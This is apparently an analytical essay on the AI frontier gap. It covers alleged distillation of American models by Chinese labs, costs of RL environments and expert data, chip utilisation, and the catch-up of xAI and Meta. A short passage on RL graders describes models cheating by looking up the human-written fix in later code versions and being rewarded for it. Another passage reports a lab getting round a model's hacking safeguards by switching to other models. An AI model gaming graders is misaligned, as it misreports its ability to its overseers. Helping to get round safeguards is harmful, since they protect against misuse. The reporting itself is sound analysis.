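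In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Hours later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning its models write before they answer. By 30 September OpenAI had linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot.

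Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make the strongest claim in a September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. This claim is hard to reconcile with the large sums that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend on their own research.

None of the three companies that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied similar charges, according to TechRadar. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common technique and the allegations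 an attempt to hold China back. Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic itself says that labs routinely distil their own models, but that doesn't address whether Alibaba used fake accounts.

### What outsiders can check

Only the American labs can see the account records. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. This evidence is sensible, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of it, and Anthropic uses the findings to argue for chip controls it already supported. OpenAI's case against Moonshot is harder to assess because, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI offered no hard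 evidence for the link.

Outsiders can look for signs of distillation in the models themselves. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that a distilled model often shares its teacher's mannerisms, and hoped that someone would turn this into a statistical test. Researchers have since compared which words and phrases different models overuse, and used the similarities to draw a kind of family tree. The results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on text from DeepSeek's models. The internet now contains a lot of chatbot text, so a model can pick up another's habits even if no one deliberately collected the other model's answers.

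If Moonshot or DeepSeek sometimes relayed customer requests to Claude, as alleged, tests run through their services could have measured Claude instead of their own models. Tests on downloaded weights, such as CAISI's, avoid this problem.

### How much compute copying saves

The best public data come from DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI lists the results by model size.

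| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

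The 7-billion-parameter student scores almost as high on MATH but 22 points lower on GPQA. The smallest student scores 33.8 percent on GPQA, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing on a four-option test. Epoch AI calculates that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. An estimate that varies this much between tests can't be a good measure of general ability.

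DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each for this, or 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. With the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic alleges, the total would be 130 billion. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek would have obtained only 1.5 billion tokens from the exchanges alleged in February, so those can hardly account for much of V4, which it released in April. DeepSeek may have collected more from other labs, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing.

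The figure of 10,000 tokens is a guess by Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects. It could greatly overstate the amount of useful text. When a model works through a long programming task, each request usually repeats the conversation so far, which gives the student model no new training data.

Epoch AI bases its guess of a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities mainly on two weaker comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

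This guess is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. One comparison counts tokens and the other counts parameters, and neither converts directly into compute. Olmo 3 also used other improvements, and the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially of factual recall. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek used R1's full probabilities to train the Qwen models, which seems inconsistent with Epoch's own count of 800,000 written examples. If DeepSeek did use those probabilities, the results overstate what a rival could achieve with text alone. DeepSeek could also see all of R1's reasoning, while Anthropic and OpenAI try to hide their models' reasoning.

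Even a small saving would affect the lag a good deal. By the earlier formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods should be 10.2 months behind. If copying saves a factor of s, the lag in months becomes

12 × log(10 / s) / log(15)

A saving of 1.6x would reduce the lag to about eight months, and 2.6x would reduce it to about six. CAISI measured a lag in that range. Reducing it to four months, as Epoch AI estimates, would take a saving of about 4x. So distillation could explain why followers are closer than their compute predicts, even if it saves less than Epoch AI thinks. But the followers' own inventions would have the same effect, and so would extra chips that outsiders don't know they have.

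### What copying can't supply

Small student models lose breadth, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. That matters less for Moonshot, whose latest model has 2.8 trillion parameters. A large student is limited by the transcripts, which contain only a small part of what the teacher knows. This may be one reason V4-Pro did well at reasoning but trailed Gemini in factual knowledge.

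A lab that copies a rival's outputs still has to do much of the reinforcement learning itself. The transcripts cover situations that the teacher model got into, but not the ones that the student model's own mistakes lead to. If the student goes wrong in 1 percent of steps and can't recover, it will finish only about 37 percent of tasks that take 100 steps. To learn to recover, it has to attempt the tasks itself. Microsoft AI (2026) made it a principle not to rely on distillation for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, arguing that imitated ability comes faster but is less robust over long training.

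According to Epoch AI, Lambert thinks that 100 billion tokens from Claude could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower would therefore need practice tasks, programs to check the answers and enough chips for its model to make millions of attempts. This seems right, although the leaders' models can now help with more of that work. Anthropic says that Zhipu AI had Claude write tasks and tests and grade other models' answers, and that Alibaba used it to develop reinforcement learning environments. The follower still has to run the attempts on its own chips. Guyot (2026) likewise concludes in *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* that collecting answers lowers some costs without removing the shortage of computing power.

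Leading labs can also withhold their best models, though they lose sales by doing so. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Partial restrictions may work too. According to Anthropic, Zhipu AI gave up collecting answers to hacking problems from Fable, a publicly available model, because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model.

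### Telling copying from independent ability

The clearest evidence of independent ability would be success at tasks for which the follower had no rival's outputs to train on. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 can't settle whether the lab has that ability. Anthropic warned that the model's hacking skills rivalled those of Claude Mythos, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026), and Zhipu AI apparently had no Mythos transcripts to copy. But if Anthropic's account is correct, Zhipu AI did have another American lab's answers to hacking challenges.

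Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is somewhat better evidence. Most of the Claude traffic that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot went to Opus models, yet K3.1 Pro matched the stronger Fable 5.1 on one index. Anthropic had also added new defences against distillation to Fable 5.1, but K3.1 Pro still arrived with a shorter lag than K3. A model that surpasses the one it was distilled from must have learned from something else too. For K3.1 Pro, this could have been Moonshot's own reinforcement learning or the outputs of another model, such as one of OpenAI's.

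Private tests provide only weak evidence of distillation. Followers are further behind on them than on public tests, which could be because they collected rivals' answers to popular kinds of question or because they tuned their models to public benchmarks. Comparing companies that distil with companies that don't would be more informative. ByteDance's founder reportedly banned the distillation of rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). However, ByteDance differs from Moonshot and DeepSeek in many other ways, so a difference in their progress would be hard to attribute to the ban.

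A lab could directly measure how much a rival's outputs help by training two copies of the same base model with equal compute, one with the rival model's transcripts and one without, and comparing them on new private tasks. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it gave no figures. If it published the size of those gains and how they change with the number of exchanges, that would remove much of the guesswork.

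## Data, human experts and engineering as sources of a lead

A trailing lab that trains on answers from a rival's model still needs its own practice tasks, people who can tell good medical advice from bad, and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working. A lab could stay ahead by having more or better resources of this kind, even without more chips or undisclosed ideas. How long that lead would last depends on whether rivals can buy the same resources and whether they would still be valuable once everyone had them.

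| Input | Can a rival buy it? | Still an edge once published? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed text | Often | Only while the law keeps rivals from using it |
| Records of how customers use a product | Rarely | Little, though new records keep arriving |
| Practice tasks with automatic graders | Yes, unless another lab has exclusive rights | Little, once rivals have trained on them |
| Experts' time | Yes | Yes, since experts still have to do the work |
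| Engineering skill | In part, by hiring | Yes, since much of it is tacit know-how |

### Licensed text and records of product use

Licensed text is a weak source of a lead because its owners can sell it to more than one lab. In February 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, and OpenAI made an agreement with Reddit three months later. The price matters more to small developers, since it is over a quarter of what Zhipu AI spent on research and training compute in a year.

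Records of product use are harder to buy, because only a company with users collects them. A coding product can supply several kinds of training signal in each session. If a programmer keeps a suggestion, the company can fine-tune a model on the request paired with the accepted code. If the programmer rewrites it, the corrected version makes a better example than the original suggestion.

The programmer's choice can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one costs 1 point and making no suggestion earns nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the average reward for a suggestion is

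3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the programmer would probably reject it. It can't learn this from public code, which contains no record of the suggestions that programmers turned down.

In the SemiAnalysis article *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say that user data let the code-editor makers Cursor and Windsurf post-train competitive models without a large lab's resources. This is good evidence that user data can replace some spending within one product. It is weaker evidence about general ability, because post-training starts from a base model that someone else may have paid to pretrain.

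Google ought to benefit most from user data, because it can see how hundreds of millions of people use Docs, Sheets and Maps. But in January 2026, Kourabi and Patel thought internal politics were hindering Google from using this data to train Gemini. Anthropic has far fewer users than Google or OpenAI and still sells the highest-scoring model, so the amount of user data alone can't decide who leads. The kind of user may matter more, because a long programming session often shows whether the work succeeded, which a casual chat usually doesn't.

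### How a task with an automatic grader works

Labs need environments for reinforcement learning. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a shopping site or a software project on a test machine. Each task has an instruction and a grader that scores the result, as Barber and Denain explain in an Epoch AI newsletter based on interviews with 18 people in the business. The grader is typically a program or another model.

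Coding environments are the most sought after. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public project, turns old software fixes into tasks:

1. The pipeline starts with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 30,000 code repositories. It keeps those that the project accepted, that describe the problem well and that add or change tests.
2. A language model reads the project's setup files and writes instructions for installing it. The pipeline uses these to build a container, an isolated copy that runs on any server.
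3. The pipeline runs the tests on the old code. At least one has to fail.
4. It applies the human programmer's fix. Every failing test must now pass, and no test that passed before may fail.
5. The description of the problem becomes the instruction, the old code becomes the starting point and the tests become the grader.

Only 21,336 tasks, about 5 percent, remain. Another project, SWE-smith, produces more tasks by having a language model insert bugs into working code and keeping the bugs that break at least one test.

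In training, the model attempts each task many times, for example 64. If all the attempts fail, or all pass, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. Even at 2 percent, all 64 attempts will fail in about 27 percent of cases (0.98⁶⁴). A lab might discard a task once its model solves it around 70 percent of the time, so a leading lab stops using tasks that would still be useful to a follower.

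Interviewees were most concerned about models cheating. If the project's files include later versions of the code, the model can look up the fix a human wrote. Suppose it does so in 2 percent of attempts and solves the task honestly in another 2 percent. The grader rewards both equally, so training strengthens both. One founder said that checking a grader against such tricks takes many rounds.

### What experts supply and who can hire them

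Unlike old software fixes, most work in law, medicine or finance doesn't come with tests, so labs hire professionals through firms such as Surge, Mercor and Scale AI. These contractors design tasks, solve them, grade the model's answers and write rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain.

Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain, and a few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers, reports hearsay of single environments costing over $10 million in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*.

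A lagging lab can afford to buy many training tasks at the usual prices. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks that it extracted from GitHub. Buying that many would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. By comparison, Zhipu AI spent $216 million a year on compute for research and training.

The vendors are also willing to sell to developers of open models. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that these developers are adopting the services Mercor built for the frontier labs. Mercor also plans to open an Asian office and wants Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge already sells to Moonshot and Zhipu AI, and that its environments played a huge part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking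 and GLM-4.6.

Chinese researchers, however, told Lambert that they had found outside data relatively poor and often preferred to build environments themselves. Both accounts could be true if the labs mainly bought tasks they couldn't easily make, such as office work with American software.

A lab can pay to keep tasks away from its rivals. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones. A vendor that could otherwise sell to four or five labs would need to charge that much just to match what it would earn from selling to all of them, so the price doesn't measure how much the buyer gains. But a lab would be unlikely to pay it unless the tasks were worth more when rivals didn't have them.

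Money also doesn't guarantee good tasks. "Finding the experts isn't that hard", one founder said, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher worried about contractors who secretly use language models to do the job. A lab that has learned to run this process well has an advantage over a new customer of the same vendor.

### Spending on data compared with compute

OpenAI forecast that it would spend $500 million on training data in 2026 and less afterwards, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. Barber and Denain put its projected research and development compute for 2026 at around $19 billion. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. Anthropic's stock-market filing put its compute and infrastructure expense at $8.945 billion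 for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

The vendors' revenue gives a rough check on these figures. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build foundation models. The Information obtained the financial document containing these numbers, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarised it for a Chinese technology site. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

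| Comparison | Data | Compute | Data relative to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, forecasts for 2026 | $0.5 billion | $19 billion | 3% |
| Anthropic, environments against compute at the first-half 2026 rate | over $1 billion a year | $18 billion a year | about 6% |
| All model companies' payments to Mercor against Anthropic's compute alone, first half of 2026 | $0.56 billion | $8.9 billion | 6% |

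None of these comparisons is exact. Anthropic's compute figure includes serving customers, its billion was only under discussion, and Mercor is one vendor among several. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annual revenue at close to $1 billion, and Scale's at over $1.4 billion in 2024. Even so, the vendors' combined revenue is clearly small compared with the labs' spending on compute.

A small share of the budget can still matter a great deal, because data and compute are more useful together. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the compute a lab spends on one task. If the model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, a run costs

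64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480

Over five runs, the task uses $2,400 of compute, so buying a badly made task to save a few hundred dollars would be a poor bargain. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It attributes the 64 attempts to DeepSeek's R1, but the R1 paper gives 16 for R1-Zero, which would reduce the total to $600. That is still within the usual price range of a task, so a faulty grader can waste as much in compute as the task cost. The argument for good data therefore still holds, and it also implies that a company that can afford frontier training can afford the data.

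### Keeping the chips busy

Engineering determines how much work a lab gets out of the chips it has. Training compute is

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Take 10,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 90 days. At 20 percent utilisation they perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 40 percent they perform 3.1 × 10²⁵. Either run costs $43 million at $2 per chip-hour. The less efficient team could match the other only by using twice as many chips or training for 180 days, for $86 million.

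Doubling utilisation therefore doubles what each dollar buys, a gain worth about three months at the growth rates used earlier. This gain counts as training compute when compute is measured in operations.

Documented training runs don't differ by that much. DeepSeek's V3 ran at about a third of its chips' 16-bit peak. Meta's largest Llama 3 model reached 38 to 43 percent on up to 16,384 H100s, according to Meta's 2024 report. The difference is at most 1.3x, or roughly a month's lead, and V3's mixture-of-experts design is harder to run efficiently. The closed labs don't publish comparable numbers, but even perfect utilisation would be only 2.5 times better than 40 percent.

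Chip failures become a serious problem as runs grow. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, one about every three hours, or one for every 51,000 chip-hours. With 100,000 equally reliable chips, training would stop every half hour. If each stop costs d minutes of repeated work and restarting, and the run otherwise continues for t minutes between stops, the share of time lost is

d / (d + t)

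If d is 10 minutes, Meta's run would lose 5 percent of its time and the larger one 25 percent. Teams learn to keep d small. When Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 older chips a few years before Llama 3, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. During the 54 days of Llama 3 training, Meta's staff had to make only three significant interventions.

Training can also become unstable, so that the model's error suddenly jumps. DeepSeek reported that V3 never had a jump it couldn't recover from, and that the company never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that only about seven things matter in training, including two that concern numerical stability and two that concern data.

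Meta and DeepSeek could both run large pretraining jobs reliably, yet neither took the lead, so this skill is necessary at the frontier but not enough. Large-scale reinforcement learning may separate the labs more. It requires running thousands of environments alongside the model, and some attempts take much longer than others. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs lean towards supervised fine-tuning because big reinforcement learning systems are hard to get working. This is only one person's impression, but the founder sells to these labs.

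Running experiments faster can also give a lab a lead. Suppose each experiment builds on the last and improves efficiency by 2 percent. A team that takes a week per experiment completes 13 in a quarter and gains 29 percent, while a team that takes two weeks gains 13 percent. Extra chips help the slower team only if they shorten the wait or let it test several ideas at once.

### Is the secret in the data?

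Some evidence suggests that closed labs are mainly concealing their post-training data work rather than an unknown algorithm. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training. The published post-training algorithms are fairly simple. Lambert and Timbers, who both worked at the Allen Institute for AI, trace them from 2022 to 2026 in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*.

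The 2022 recipe fine-tuned a model on human examples, trained a second model to predict human preferences, and used that second model's scores as rewards. In 2025, R1 made reinforcement learning with checkable answers the main stage of the recipe. Several 2026 recipes, including DeepSeek V4's, train specialist models and merge them into one. Timbers says merging takes only some tweaks to existing reinforcement learning software.

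Making the specialists is much more work. Each needs its own tasks and graders, so a large company can give each subject to a separate team. Lambert says building Olmo 3, the institute's open reasoning model, strained its organisation, which is partly why the recipe stayed simple. The model came out ten months after R1. Timbers adds that academic laboratories can't afford much data.

Some published details may be of little use to a rival. The reports on Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both recommend changing the randomness of the model's answers during training, but in opposite directions. Either the direction matters little or the right direction depends on the rest of the training recipe.

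This evidence comes from developers who publish their recipes, so it can't rule out that OpenAI or Anthropic has a better algorithm that nobody outside has thought of. Published recipes also contain lessons about methods. For example, Nvidia learned only after its teams had developed specialist models in parallel that specialists trained in very different ways don't merge well.

Job advertisements have so far revealed little about labs' work on data. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) examined openings at six companies in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. ByteDance wanted engineers to speed up models on Nvidia chips and others who knew Chinese chips, while DeepSeek was hiring for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. These openings support the view that compute and engineering are pressing concerns, but the study doesn't count jobs in data or post-training. Among American labs, Barber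 and Denain point to advertisements from xAI and Anthropic for people to build environments. Advertisements show only what a company still needs, and a careful lab can word them vaguely.

American labs' job advertisements asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience. Chinese labs' asked for 1.6, or 3.4 counting only the advertisements that gave a number. This difference should be a serious handicap for the Chinese labs if frontier engineering takes many years to learn. But Lambert found that students were core contributors at all the Chinese labs he visited, and he thinks their willingness to do unglamorous work helps.

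The labs' dealings with vendors suggest that they want to protect their choice of data as well as the data itself. After Meta took over much of Scale AI, several labs mostly stopped using the firm, which Kourabi and Patel attribute to fear that Meta would learn what data they wanted. Barber and Denain likewise mention confidentiality as one reason to build environments in-house. Vendors can also be hacked. Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that Mercor suffered a high-profile breach in March 2026.

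That choice is itself a secret method under the definition used here. A rule such as "use tasks that the model solves between 3 and 70 percent of the time, and spend half the budget on coding" fits on a page and could save a rival months of trials. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, Raffel (2025) doubts that data work can be separated from the rest at all, since the best way to filter pretraining text may depend on which abilities post-training is meant to bring out.

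The claim about data is probably right to reject a single hidden algorithm as the explanation for the lead, but it doesn't show that secrets are unimportant. Amodei says that environments are meant to produce general ability, not to teach every skill separately. If so, the most valuable thing to know is which mixture of tasks improves performance on new ones. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well than others. A rival that learned this could move its budget to coding or office work the same day, though it would still have to pay for the new tasks and the compute to train on them.

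## Rich latecomers as a test of whether the frontier can be bought

Some companies could pay for chips, data, experts and engineers all at once, but began serious work only after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were ahead. They are the closest thing to a natural experiment that separates the effects of scale and secret methods, which usually go together. If compute is enough, a latecomer with as much computing power as the leaders should match their models after a training cycle or two, but if secret methods are decisive, it should stay behind until it learns them.

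The two predictions may differ by only a few months, since private methods worth 2x put the leaders three months ahead of a latecomer with equal compute. The size of the gap is therefore less informative than how it changes after a company gets new chips or new staff.

Rich latecomers are an imperfect test, because a company that builds a large cluster also tends to hire from the leaders, and the new employees bring methods with them. Chips also take time to arrive, so a model may come out a year or more after the company announces the cluster that trains it, and the company benefits from what others publish in the meantime. From outside, a badly managed company can also look just like one that lacks a secret method.

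### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven others, many of them researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, so it had people who knew how other labs worked. At first it had few chips. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December, much of it for Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. By xAI's account, installing the first 100,000 H100s took 122 days, and doubling the number of chips took another 92.

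Grok 3 came out in February 2025, seven months after training began at Colossus. It did well on benchmarks but seems to have needed an enormous amount of compute. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, 94 times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. xAI reported that Grok 3 scored 79.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, against 75.9 percent for V3. By the slope from the study of 809 models, that four-point difference should take only about twice the compute.

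This comparison probably exaggerates the inefficiency. xAI has not disclosed Grok 3's training compute, and the model's advantage in graduate-level science was larger (75.4 percent against 59.1). Even so, Epoch AI considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size, though it gives no figures. But GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released ten days after Grok 3, looked inefficient too. Very large pretraining runs may have brought only small gains at the time, even for a lab with many private methods.

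xAI said that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The model ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index then, with 73 points to 70 each for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 took first place about four weeks later. At Grok 4's release, xAI was 28 months old and had been training on its own large cluster for a year. Grok 4 is the best evidence that money can buy a place at the frontier, though it helped that reasoning models were new and that DeepSeek had published R1's method in January.

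xAI then fell well behind and recovered. According to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August 2026, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Claude Opus 5. Grok 4.3 had scored 38 on the same scale. The new model was also economical to use. It finished long office tasks in about 53 steps on average, where Opus 5 took 103. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI in February, by which time half of the twelve founders had left. The company's know-how evidently did not depend on those founders, or it had found replacements.

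In September xAI released Grok 4.7, which has a larger base model and went through longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compares it with Claude Fable 5.1 on seven tests. Grok won three, including legal work by 19.6 percent to 6.7, and lost four, including long command-line tasks by 38.0 percent to 57.9. The company chose the tests and left out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. But Grok cost $6 per million output tokens, about an eighth as much as Fable 5.1.

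Musk does not claim to have caught up. When a user asked on 10 November whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, he said no, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). He thought Grok 5 should be able to, perhaps in two or three months. A year earlier he had promised that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure. xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not appeared by 7 December.

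Part of xAI's recent delay came from rewriting software, rather than from a lack of chips or secret methods. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that xAI replaced two widely used software packages with its own systems, written in C and C++, for reinforcement learning and for running models. The rewrite took six to eight months and involved engineers who had written software for SpaceX's rockets and satellites. Musk gave it as one reason why Grok 4.8 took longer. xAI also extensively revised its fine-tuning data. If the new software makes later training faster, xAI's current scores understate what it can do with its chips.

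Musk's plans for Grok 5 rely heavily on size. In November 2025 he said it would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4. By April 2026, xAI was training seven models at its second site, Colossus II, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, and Musk had not said which would become Grok 5. If training text grows in proportion to parameters and the share of parameters in use stays the same, the 6-trillion-parameter model needs four times Grok 3's pretraining compute and the 10-trillion-parameter model needs 11 times. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, it would have risen about 19-fold in the 22 months since Grok 3. So even the larger model might not give xAI more compute per run than its rivals, unless it uses much more text or reinforcement learning.

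xAI also doesn't keep all its chips for itself. 凤凰网 reports that, according to a SpaceX filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Colossus II also supplies computing power to Anthropic under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips. If chips were all that xAI needed to overtake Anthropic, renting them to Anthropic would be a strange decision. It makes more sense if Anthropic can earn more from each chip and pays accordingly, or if xAI can't yet use them all. Either would suggest that something other than hardware limits xAI. SpaceX might also just prefer steady income to a risky race.

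### Meta

Meta had chips long before it had a frontier model. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would have computing power equal to 600,000 H100s by the end of the year. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models to widespread disappointment. A version of the larger one, Maverick, had come second in a ranking based on users' votes, but Meta had tuned that version for conversation. The version it released came 32nd.

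Maverick was a small effort for a company with so many chips. It uses 17 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek's V3. Behemoth, a much larger model from which Maverick had partly learned, was a better test of scale. With 288 billion active parameters and at least 30 trillion training tokens, it would have taken about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times V3's total. Meta never released it, and Epoch AI mentions reports that the company discussed abandoning it for a closed model. In this case, a lot of compute without good enough methods did not produce a model worth releasing.

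Meta responded by hiring. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Most of the first eleven recruits Zuckerberg announced had worked at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. In his memo, he credited one of them, Trapit Bansal, with pioneering the kind of reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that such offers were only for a few senior people.

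Even these sums can be reasonable for a company with enough chips. If a recruit brings methods that multiply the value of all the lab's compute by m, and the lab spends S dollars a year on compute for research and training, then the recruit is worth roughly

(m − 1) × S

in the first year. With S at $5 billion, a recruit who improves efficiency by 2 percent is worth $100 million. At a start-up that spends $50 million, the same recruit would have to triple its efficiency. So the companies with the most compute should bid the most for people who know useful methods, which makes it harder still to tell what a rich company owes to chips and what to methods.

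Meta paid $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale. At the research prices used earlier, that would have bought about 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for eleven training runs as large as the highest hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. Some of the money was for a share in a data business rather than for Wang and a few colleagues, but Meta probably would not have spent so much this way if it had thought more chips would solve its problem.

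The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after Meta set it up. Meta said its new training methods could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If methods across the field improve about threefold a year, ordinary progress since Llama 4 would account for a factor of three in that tenfold gain. Meta would have caught up by the remaining factor of about 3.3, equal to about five months at the growth rates used earlier. This estimate is rough because Meta made the measurement itself and Maverick was an easy model to beat.

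Muse Spark 1.3 was Meta's fourth release in five months, and in early September it ranked behind only two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Meta had so far given the model's highest-scoring version only to partners. In October, Meta released two closed models, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026) reports that Full scored 56 at launch, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

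Eighteen months after Llama 4, Meta appeared to be almost level with the leaders. Its chips can't explain the whole turnaround, because it already had many of them in 2025. The new researchers can't explain all of it either, because other things changed too. New managers arrived with them, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a "ground-up overhaul" that began fourteen months before the release. Meta trained both models at Prometheus, a new data centre that can draw about a gigawatt of power. It could also read DeepSeek's account of how to train a reasoning model, which came out too late to help Llama 4 much.

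Meta credits larger base models for some of the improvement. It compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks that post-training had targeted and tasks that it had not. At equal scores on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others. Meta concludes that post-training carries over better to unfamiliar tasks when the base model is larger and stronger. This fits the idea that breadth comes largely from scale, but the comparison doesn't isolate size, because the newer base model probably also had better data and methods.

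### The scores after October

Meta's gap widened when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index on 27 October. In the new version, tests with private questions or withheld answers carry 60 percent of the weight. The table lists scores on the new version, and the cost per task where Artificial Analysis gives one.

| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | $26.54 |
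| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | – |
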